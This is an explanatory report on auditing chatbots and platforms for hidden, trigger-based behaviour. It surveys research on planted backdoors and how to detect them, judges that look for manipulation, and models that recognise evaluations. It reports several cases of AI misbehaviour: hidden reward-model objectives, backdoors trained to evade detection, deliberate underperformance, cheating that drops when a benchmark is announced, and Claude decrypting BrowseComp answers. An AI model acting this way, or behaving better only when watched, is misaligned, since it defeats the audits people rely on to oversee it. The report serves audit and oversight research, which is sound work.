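Human auditors have faced a similar test. For Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed a reward model would rate highly. A reward model scores another model's responses during training. They invented 52 biases for these reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and taught Claude about them.

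Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. After an initial period, each team learned of one odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. In the fastest success, one researcher took 90 minutes and found the key training documents by inspecting the model's internal activity.

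The result fits the idea that outside access is not enough, but the evidence is weak. Even if access to the data made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail was the team without it. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also notes that a real model may not have a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

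The game also required more than a platform audit normally does. Teams could see some of the symptoms, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, just by chatting with the model, but they struggled to find the common cause. An audit of a job site can show that men see more ads for well-paid jobs without explaining why, and that finding is useful by itself. By that standard, an outside team that listed many of the odd behaviors would have partly succeeded, even if it never mentioned reward models.

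### Judges that do not know what to look for

Even if an auditor's queries set off a hidden behavior, the judge still has to recognize it. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested this step separately. It defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including covert advertising, emotional manipulation and insecure code, and used instructions and routing rules to make two small unmodified models show them when a trigger was present.

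The test set had 4,000 prompts, half of which contained a trigger. In one version of the test, the judge was told which kind of manipulation to look for, and in the other, only that the response might be manipulative. The last two columns below are calculated from the judges' average error rates.

| Judge | Told what to look for? | Cases missed | False alarms on clean responses | Flags that are correct if half of responses are manipulative | Flags that are correct if 1% are |
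|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 12% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 20% | 19% | 81% | 4% |
| o3 | Yes | 22% | 10% | 89% | 7% |
| o3 | No | 52% | 3% | 94% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 7% | 15% | 86% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 2% | 66% | 60% | 1% |

Without a description of what to look for, o3 missed half of the cases and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the clean responses. GPT-4.1 also got worse, but by less. The newer GPT-5.4 flagged 10% of the clean responses, fewer than GPT-4.1, but it missed more cases (27%). Describing all ten kinds at once helped, though o3 still missed a third of the cases.

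When manipulation is rare, most of a judge's flags are wrong, even if it knows what to look for. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that a ban on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, would be hard to enforce with current methods. The manipulation in their tests was overt and fit into a single response, which made it easier to detect. However, the scoring was harsh, because some flags counted as false alarms when they correctly identified a different kind of manipulation from the one in the answer key.

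More importantly for platform methods, each judge had to decide whether a single response was manipulative without seeing another for comparison. Srivastav and colleagues point out that nobody has defined what a manipulation-free response from a deployed model would look like. A paired comparison avoids part of this problem because each answer serves as the standard for the other. If one answer was written for a wealthy user and the other for a poor user, the judge only has to identify which recommends the more expensive product. This does not help with a model that manipulates everyone equally, but such a behavior has no trigger to find.

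### How far these tests resemble platform audits

Most of the techniques above try to get a model to disclose its hidden behavior. Platform auditors instead change something about the user and measure how the results differ, because a video recommender cannot answer questions about itself.

The two approaches also use language models differently. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, a language model operated the accounts on X under a fixed rule. Any bias in how it reacted to posts should largely cancel out in comparisons between two versions of the same persona. Petri and the AuditBench agent adapt their questions to the target's answers, which is a good way to explore but means no two conversations differ only in the trigger.

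The planted models also lack most of what surrounds a deployed chatbot, including user accounts, saved memories and outside filters, so tests on them cannot measure how well an audit finds triggers in an account's history. In other ways the tests are easier than a real audit, because the auditor may know that something has been planted and the researchers can compare the model with an unmodified copy. Outsiders almost never have such a copy of a commercial model.

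No published study appears to have tested simulated accounts, donated data or a full set of paired profiles against planted behaviors. The closest tests are the swapped politicians and the AuditBench agent's comparison of users from different companies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses real WildChat conversations, but as harmless training material for a method that needs access to the model's internals. One of its planted behaviors would make a good target for paired profiles, because the model gives politically slanted answers only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position.

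Testing paired profiles on a planted behavior would not be expensive. In one possible design, with illustrative numbers, a team would take AuditBench's public model with Contextual Optimism and ask people who don't know its planted behavior to list 50 facts about users and 20 kinds of request. Suppose the model gives purely positive feedback to 20% of ordinary users and 70% of Anthropic researchers. With a Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 combinations, detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 36 responses per combination, or roughly 37,000 in total with a neutral group for each kind of request. A second run on the unmodified model would show how many of the findings are false.

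The most interesting result might be whether "works at Anthropic" was on the list. If only three of ten groups listed it, no number of queries would raise the success rate above 30%. Sample size formulas cannot provide this figure, and nobody has measured it yet.

A test of data donation would be slower, because volunteers would need to use a model with a planted behavior for their own purposes for several weeks. Researchers could do this ethically only if the behavior were harmless and the volunteers had agreed to use a model with an undisclosed quirk. The volunteers would be watching for something odd, so their reports would overstate how often ordinary users notice a hidden behavior. Their conversation records would be more useful, because an auditor who didn't know the quirk could search them without relying on the volunteers' suspicions.

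## What each kind of access lets an auditor see

An auditor's access determines which triggers they can test. A model with a planted behavior usually runs on the researchers' own computers, where an auditor can rewrite its instructions, feed it raw text or train it further. An auditor of a commercial chatbot may have only the chat window.

| Access | Triggers an auditor can test | Mostly out of reach |
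|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Wording, facts about the user, account history, memory, subscription, date | The system prompt; any search that needs many thousands of queries |
| API | Wording, stated facts about the user, system prompts, a claimed date | Product memory, routers, filters and tools |
| The same model at another host | The same as the API, plus whether a behavior belongs to one company's service | Models that only one company offers |
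| Downloadable weights | Any text, plus unusual internal activity | Everything the product adds; arbitrary passphrases |
| Code and training data | Conditions written into the code or present in the training examples | Settings stored elsewhere; behavior that only the trained model reveals |

### The chat interface

Some triggers exist only in the product, such as a saved memory, a paid plan or the rule that sends emotional messages to a different ChatGPT model. Others could in principle be tested elsewhere, but auditors can access only the product.

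Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, through the company's mobile app. They took Amazon's published example questions and rewrote them in five other English dialects, using software based on linguists' data. They also made versions without capitals or punctuation and versions with typos, for 720 prompts in total. Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in the minority dialects, and typos made this problem worse. On one jacket's product page, it answered "is this jacket machine washable?" with washing instructions but answered "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to different jackets. Amazon built Rufus on a custom model connected to its product catalog, so tests of a public model would have revealed little about it.

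Querying a product by hand is slow, so Harvey and colleagues suggest building a copy by extracting the chatbot's system prompt and giving it to the same underlying model through the API. The auditor needs to know both the model and the prompt, and should compare the copy with the real chatbot on a small set of questions. Even a good copy lacks the product's other parts. For example, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, Khanmigo, does arithmetic with a separate calculator. The researchers got a realistic-looking system prompt from Khanmigo just by asking, but a copy built from that prompt could make arithmetic mistakes that students would never see.

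Even when automated, chat access is much better suited to confirming a candidate trigger than to searching for one. The Stanford study *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* used software to operate ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It sent at most 150 queries every three hours, or 1,200 a day, to respect the providers' limits and avoid setting off bot detection. At that rate, finding the earlier example of a trigger that appears in 1 of 10,000 queries would take 40 days, and finding one that appears in 1 of a million would take 11 years. Confirming a correct guess would take four queries.

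### How far API results apply to the product

An API allows many more queries, but the results may not apply to the product. Between March and May 2026, the Stanford researchers sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven chat systems and to the closest matching API models. They switched off memory, used a fresh browser profile for each trial, disabled tools where possible and submitted both versions of each question within seconds of each other.

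On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat interface. All seven systems did worse in the chat interface, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, but the gaps on individual benchmarks varied far more. Higher scores are better in every row below.

| What the benchmark measures | System | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 44.2% |
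| Common-sense reasoning | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Reliable factual knowledge | Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 63.1% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The sycophancy benchmark gives the model a personal conflict, then a version with the moral roles reversed. It checks whether the model takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 27% of cases through the API and 56% in the chat interface. An auditor who used only the API would have underestimated this behavior by about half.

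The researchers then tried to reproduce the chat results by changing the API's settings. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers vary more from run to run, much like those in the chat interface, but reduced the average size of the accuracy gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (This average is larger than 3.4 because it ignores the direction of each gap and covers five systems.) Settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy, and the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of the cases tested. Some of the gap may exist because the companies serve different versions of a model through the API and the chat interface, but the researchers could not check this.

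Repeated chat answers also agreed with each other less often (94.8% of the time) than repeated API answers (96.9%). For GPT-5.4 Thinking on the common-sense benchmark, the figures were 77.5% for chat and 95.9% for the API. An auditor therefore needs to measure the noise floor in the chat interface itself, because an auditor who relies on an API estimate could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a trigger.

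The gap can also go the other way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to delusional or conspiratorial users. A language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns, each run once in four settings: ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through the chat interface and through the API. Research assistants pasted the messages into the chat interface by hand and graded the replies. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. It also showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API, such as reinforcing a delusion. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the chat interface than through the API.

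The figure of 40 is imprecise, because each setting had only 280 replies and the API version must have made very few referrals. But the contrast is striking, because OpenAI says the two API models are meant for evaluating how the chat versions behave. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT switches to a stricter model for emotional messages. The API tests took place in early October 2025, a few weeks after reports of this switching. If the chat tests took place at about the same time, a stricter model may have written some of the replies attributed to ChatGPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody can test this switching at scale through the API.

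Because the gap varies in size and direction, an auditor cannot apply a single correction to API results. A reasonable compromise is to search for candidate triggers through the API, where queries are cheap, and then test the most promising ones in the product. This still misses every behavior the product itself creates.

### Models that change during an audit

A company can update a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October API results with those from SpiralBench, an automated test that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October, the ratio had reversed. Differences in procedure between the two separate projects could have contributed, but ChatGPT-4o's API results stayed roughly the same, so a change in ChatGPT-5 is the more likely explanation.

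If an auditor had tested a trigger in August and its control in October, the update would have looked like an effect of the trigger. Auditors can prevent this by sending the two kinds of prompt in random order, or by sending each pair at the same time, as the Stanford researchers did.

Live experiments on users cause a different problem, because two accounts can get different versions of a product on the same day. Suppose a company gives half of its accounts a new version that raises some behavior from 5% to 15%. If an auditor uses one account for the trigger and one for the control, there is a 50% chance that they get different versions. Sending 1,000 prompts from each would then produce a highly significant difference unrelated to the trigger. With ten accounts in each group, the chance that all the trigger accounts get one version and all the control accounts get the other is about 1 in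 500,000. The auditor should also compare per-account averages, because a thousand prompts from one account give little information about the others. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* spread its trials over several accounts and found no significant differences between them, so live experiments do not affect every audit.

Auditors can also check whether an API still serves the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, addresses this question. One way to check is to send a fixed set of prompts many times, on two dates or to two providers, and compare the two sets of responses with the permutation test AdFisher used for ads.

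Running the check every day would show roughly when a model changed. With enough responses, it will also detect harmless changes, just as a large test detects the periods in "R.A. Fisher". A "no difference" result applies only to the prompts in the set. Lamerton and Roger's secret-loyalty models barely differed from the originals on ordinary conversations, so a check using such conversations would probably not detect that a company had swapped one in. The fixed set should therefore include the candidate triggers.

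### Comparing hosts to locate a behavior

When several companies offer the same open model, an auditor can use the differences between them to work out where a behavior comes from.

| In the developer's own service | At another host | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The weights |
| Present | Absent | The developer's filters, instructions or a modified copy of the model |
| Absent | Present | The developer's service suppresses it, or the other host added it |

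DeepSeek-R1 fits the second row. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* measured how far each model's answers were from those of other models, using both text embeddings and a language-model judge. On China-related questions, R1's answers stood out when it ran on DeepSeek's own service but not when Amazon hosted it. The two versions were nearly indistinguishable on questions about American politics, which served as a control because a general difference between the hosts would have affected those answers too.

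The study found the same pattern at an American company. It tested the Meta AI chatbot and Llama 4, the open model behind it, with 50 questions about Meta. The chatbot's answers stood out in nearly all five categories, while the open model's did not.

These results suggest that the behavior comes from the service, but they don't show whether the cause is a filter, a hidden instruction or a different version of the model. The comparison models were mostly Western, so R1 might have stood out less if more of them had been Chinese. Comparing the two hosts' answers directly would be more informative than testing whether each stands out from other models, since one version could fall just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it.

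When CrowdStrike ran R1's weights without DeepSeek's service, the model still refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Some of R1's China-related behaviors may therefore come from its weights, and others, like the one absent at Amazon, from DeepSeek's service. An auditor should repeat the comparison for each behavior.

### What weights add

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for AI audits, and that auditors also need access to a system's internals and to material such as documentation, code and deployment details. Bekavac and Mayer cite this argument and add that tests of outputs can show how a system behaves but not why. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can hide a backdoor from any feasible number of queries, which supports the case for more access. But having the weights does not guarantee a better audit, since the most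 successful tools in AuditBench needed only inputs and outputs.

An auditor who downloads a model's weights has a fixed copy, so they can repeat the audit a year later and rule out interference from live experiments. They can also run as many queries as their hardware allows and train the model further. Two recent methods for finding hidden behavior rely on this further training.

The method of Kane and colleagues relies on the idea that a model which already has a behavior needs less training to show it openly. The auditor trains the model on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behavior but updates only a small, randomly chosen fraction p of the trainable parameters. A judge then scores how strongly the model shows the behavior, and the auditor computes

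R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is the score after the limited training and e(1) is the score after training all the parameters. If R is close to 1, the limited training was nearly as effective as full training, which suggests that the behavior was already in the model.

The researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When they trained 5% of its parameters on examples of this behavior, R was 0.64. R was 0 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished all five of the team's models with planted behaviors from matching controls, though none of the ten prompting attacks had done so. When the team compared the five behaviors within each model, without controls, the method identified the planted behavior in four of the five models.

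The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but has to guess the behavior, the reverse of a paired comparison. A positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behavior. They compared seven AuditBench models with an ordinary Qwen3 model that lacked their additional training, so some of the difference could come from that training in general rather than from the hidden behavior. Models that had learned a harmless habit in the same way would be a better control.

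Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that requires no guess about either the trigger or the behavior:

1. The auditor takes the suspect model and a public model that is presumed clean.
2. The auditor trains the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's.
3. Both models read a wide range of other prompts.
4. The auditor looks for the prompts on which their internal activity still differs most.

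The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing, but the training prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so it does not learn the hidden part. For each prompt x, one version of the score is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_clean, h_suspect))

where h is a list of numbers describing a model's internal activity at one layer, cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, and the sum runs over the layers.

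The researchers tested the method on 12 models with 518 groups of ten prompts. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, although they did not trigger the behavior. This is a major advantage over testing outputs, where a prompt that nearly triggers the behavior usually looks the same as any other prompt that doesn't trigger it. For the eight models with backdoors, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for a random order.

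The method was much weaker at finding political censorship in two Chinese models that the researchers had not modified. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. The researchers also do not expect the method to find an arbitrary passphrase, because there are no related prompts that would reveal it.

The method ranks groups but doesn't determine whether a model has a hidden behavior. Some group always ranks first, even in a clean model, and a cutoff at the top 5% would always flag about 26 of the 518 groups. To estimate the rate of false alarms, researchers would need to apply the method to many clean models and have auditors who don't know which models are clean judge whether each one has a hidden behavior.

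Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, and concluded that this cannot be done without weakening it. In one version, the activation rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st. The lower rate makes the backdoor less useful to an attacker, but a backdoor that works about half the time can still do a lot of harm, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed this one.

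### What code and training data add

Code can reveal activity that has no effect on outputs. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's September 2025 release allows Grok to label posts as politically left, right or neutral. No part of the released code uses the label to rank posts, so an audit with simulated accounts could not have detected the labeling. But the system can log how many posts with each label it showed a user, along with the user's ID. This logging is off by default, and the code doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what X does with the records.

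Code can also suggest candidate triggers. In 2023, if an author had a blue checkmark, X's code multiplied their posts' scores by four for followers and by two for everyone else. Users can buy the checkmark through a subscription. The explicit multipliers no longer run in the 2025 release, but the author's checkmark is still an input to the model that ranks posts. The code does not show whether the checkmark raises or lowers a post's rank. An auditor could test this with pairs of accounts that differ only in the checkmark.

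Reading code can also produce false alarms. Bekavac and Mayer started from the feed that users see, traced each part of it back through the code, and kept only the code that the current system can reach. They found 36 references to missing settings in old code that no longer runs. Without this check, they could have reported mechanisms that X had already abandoned.

The released code also leaves out most of the values that matter. It sets to zero all 30 weights that determine how much a like, reply or other reaction counts. X sets the real values elsewhere, and they can differ between groups of users in an experiment. An auditor reading the code should therefore expect such experiments but can't tell which accounts are in them. The study did not cover the rewritten version that X published in January 2026.

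For a chatbot, the equivalent code would include the system prompt, the filters and the rules for choosing a model. It could show exactly when ChatGPT switches models for an emotional message, but it would not explain a behavior the model learned in training, such as OpenAI's goblins. The training data is more useful for that. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams that had access to the training data found the hidden objective.

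Training data also gives an auditor the best chance of finding a secret passphrase that someone installed through poisoned documents, because the phrase has to appear in them. The auditor would still need a way to pick out only about 250 such documents from many millions, for example by looking for strange strings that appear repeatedly before similar text. A developer that planted the passphrase itself could remove those documents before sharing the data.

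## Systems that can tell they are being audited

Most audits assume that the auditor gets the same responses as ordinary users. A system that misbehaves only when nobody is auditing it breaks this assumption. The trigger is then the absence of an audit, so auditing the system removes the trigger.

A company may recognize the auditor's account or queries and serve the auditor something different from what other users get. The model may also detect a test from its content, even if nobody at the company intended this. Realistic accounts help only with the first problem, and realistic questions help mainly with the second.

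### Companies that recognize the auditor

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognized the agency's laboratory test. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions from moving cars; more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed it. On the road, two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

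Uber's Greyball program recognized people rather than tests. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that Uber had used it to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers in cities that had not approved the service. In Portland in 2014, officials who opened the app saw cars that did not exist. Uber defended the program as a way to refuse users who violated its terms of service, but soon said it would stop using Greyball against local regulators.

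A company can also recognize the queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms in Japan. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for in its public ad library, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads that came up, so the problem looked smaller to the regulators than it was.

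There is less evidence about simulated accounts. Platforms openly block many of them, as X did when it rejected some of the accounts in the 2024 audit. No public case seems to show a platform keeping a suspected research account open and quietly giving it a different feed. But a researcher with only simulated accounts would be unlikely to notice this, because there would be nothing to compare them with.

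### Models that recognize a test

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one; guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

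Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show that it considers the question during an ordinary test.

The study also found that models from every family rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than transcripts written by other models. This effect remained when a new model rewrote up to the last nine messages. This is a problem for auditors who replay old conversations, because a replay can still carry traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. Auditors can avoid this problem by using only users' first messages.

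*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model may recognize a test. It may notice that the environment is unrealistic, for example because a tool returns implausible results, or it may find the task itself suspicious. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute took records of their own staff's coding sessions with Claude, summarized the tasks, and ran the same tasks in a simulation built on Petri. When the models compared a simulated session with a real one, they mostly could not tell which was the test. The most accurate model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

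The models were much better at recognizing a test when the simulation gave them a chance to sabotage AI safety research. In their reasoning, they often noted that the situation was more sensitive than ordinary work. A test's subject can therefore give it away even when the environment is realistic. This is somewhat encouraging for platform-style audits, because many of their questions are ones people ask every day, such as requests for cheap flights.

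Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it will not be caught.

### Silence about being tested

Many developers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions tests in its reasoning. This is unreliable because mentions can become rarer even as models get better at identifying tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite an example from the UK institute in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

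Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. The model marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, 14.8% of its answers to real WildChat messages, and only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the system prompt said the interaction was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%.

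The researchers then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity, without using any information about what the symbol meant. None was reliable, so access to a model's weights does not yet let an auditor determine whether the model silently recognized a particular test.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

When a model recognizes an audit, the results are invalid only if it changes its behavior in response, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' own values bias their answers, a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost every model tested. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior when it suppressed that model's internal representations of being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite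 a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers.

Newer models may change their behavior more when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced the slightly older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a few days of work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

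*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge using interpretability tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so readers cannot correct the results for the effect.

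Models do not always look better when they recognize an evaluation. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that telling models about the evaluation slightly increased deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted the answers instead of finding them.

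An auditor can test whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by running a paired comparison in which half of the prompts include a notice of evaluation. But the model may also recognize the prompts without the notice as tests, which makes the measured effect too small. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it treats a request as real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of the prompts without the notice, it misbehaves on 2% of them, and adding the notice lowers that rate to zero. The measured difference is then 2 percentage points instead of 20, and detecting it takes about 380 responses per group. A small effect is therefore reassuring only if the prompts without the notice seem real to the model.

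### When the audited party may change its answers

In a separate line of research, researchers study what an auditor can conclude when the audited company may lie. Most of this work concerns classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans.

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a company that lies about the reasons for its decisions to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but blames their shoes. They prove that a single explanation can never expose the lie, because the company can always invent an innocent rule that would have produced the same decision. A chatbot's stated reason for refusing a request is no better evidence of the real reason.

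If a bouncer blames someone's shoes for turning them away but admits another person wearing the same shoes, the shoes cannot be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and measured how rare such pairs are in 30 small neural networks trained on German credit data. Replacing one applicant's sex and marital status with another's changed the decision in 0.27% of cases, and swapping four sensitive attributes at once changed it in 4.25%. At those rates, an auditor would need about 1,700 comparisons in the first case and 110 in the second for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent pair (the paper estimates 2,555 and 160). With a language model, one such pair could just be noise.

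In 2022, Yan and Zhang proposed what they called manipulation-proof auditing. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) explains the idea:

1. The auditor knows what general kind of model the company uses.
2. The company must stand by each answer, so it cannot later answer the same query differently.
3. Each answer rules out some of the possible models.
4. The auditor continues until all the remaining models have nearly the same value of the property in question, such as the gap in approval rates between men and women.

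The company can then switch to any model that fits its answers without changing the result by much. If a lender used a single income cutoff, for example, a few well-chosen queries would narrow down where the cutoff was. A large language model could fit the same answers in far too many ways, and it doesn't answer consistently even when its developer is honest. More importantly, the second step assumes that a request gets the same answer no matter who makes it, which excludes Greyball, where Uber's answer depended on who was asking.

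An auditor can also compare the system's answers with independent knowledge, such as a set of posts that any reasonable moderation filter should allow. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works only if the knowledge stays private. A company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. For language models, this is a reason to keep some test prompts and expected answers unpublished.

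Very little lying may be enough. Godinot and colleagues show that to hide a gap between two groups, a company has to change at least

m = (d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap the auditor accepts, and n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group. If the gap is one percentage point too large and the audit has 200 queries about each group, changing two answers is enough. Suppose the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the 400 queries, and the company cannot tell which 20. The chance that either change affects one of them is only about 10%.

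The proposed solution is to make the company answer a much larger set of queries, then use cryptography to retrieve a subset of the answers without revealing which ones the auditor will use. To be confident of passing, the company must falsify many more answers, which makes the auditor more likely to catch it. This requires a regulator who can impose the procedure. The answers the auditor already knows must also cover the candidate triggers, as with checks for whether a model has changed.

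### Checking one source against another

When a company provides a special API for auditors, they can use the public product as a second source of data. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who sees only the API cannot detect manipulation that brings the results within the permitted limit. The paper cites differences that researchers found between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. These differences could have come from faults in the API rather than manipulation, but researchers could find them only by comparing the API with the public interface.

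The two sources don't have to match perfectly. The auditor estimates how often they would disagree if the company were honest, and raises an alarm if they disagree significantly more often. In a simulation, a model predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men, but its answers on the audit API were altered to appear to meet an 80% standard. Women's and men's records had to be matched by guessing gender from first names, and the guesses were right 94.2% of the time. Checking 127 of 750 queries against the public version caught the deception 70% of the time.

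The paper also proves that the estimate of honest disagreement must not come from the company. If the company can persuade the auditor that the two sources normally differ by 10%, it can hide a manipulation of that size. Auditors of chatbots should therefore measure this normal difference themselves.

### An agreement test across three routes

The same idea extends to the three routes that platform auditors already use: the API, simulated accounts and volunteers' own accounts. The auditor sends the same questions through each route, with and without a candidate trigger. The raw answers will differ between routes for ordinary reasons, such as differences between chat interfaces and APIs, so the auditor should compare how much the trigger changes the answers on each route. The numbers below are illustrative.

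| Route | Behavior with the trigger | Behavior with a placebo | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| Simulated accounts | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Volunteers' accounts | 18% | 4% | 14 points |

The effect is 13 points larger on volunteers' accounts than on simulated ones. If each percentage is based on 200 independent responses, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. If the behavior had appeared in only 9% of the volunteers' responses to the trigger, the auditor would need about 920 responses per group for 80% power, far more than most volunteer studies could collect with one response per person.

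The test depends on several assumptions:

- The company and the model fail to recognize at least one route.
- The trigger is something the auditor can send through every route, such as a phrase. A month of account history would not qualify.
- The auditor uses all the routes in the same period, so that an update cannot affect only one of them.
- Innocent differences between the routes do not make the trigger itself stronger or weaker.

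The last assumption is the weakest. A disagreement shows that the trigger has different effects on different routes. It does not show that anyone recognized an audit, let alone intended to deceive.

| Where the effect appears | How recognition could explain it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Only on volunteers' accounts | The company treats simulated accounts and API users differently | Memory, account age, or the kind of people who volunteer |
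| On both kinds of account but not the API | The company gives API users a cleaner model | The product's instructions, filters or choice of model |
| Only through the API | The company hides the behavior where the public would see it | A filter in the product blocks it for everyone |
| Nowhere | The company or the model recognizes the questions on every route | The behavior does not exist, or is too rare to detect |

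Further comparisons can narrow down the first case. Switching memory off on every account would show whether memory matters. Some volunteers could also open new accounts, which would have a real person behind them but no history. If the effect appeared there, account history could not explain why the simulated accounts lacked it, and recognition would become a more likely explanation. A similar comparison between inspectors' phones and ordinary riders' phones would probably have exposed Greyball.

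With 200 responses per group, even an exact match between the volunteers' results and those from the simulated accounts would have ruled out only differences larger than about five points.

The test also fails completely if every route reveals the audit. Even volunteers, whose accounts have real histories, ask questions that the auditor wrote. A model that recognizes these questions as a test will behave well on all three routes, so the results will agree. A company could do the same by recognizing the wording, as Meta did with the regulators' searches.

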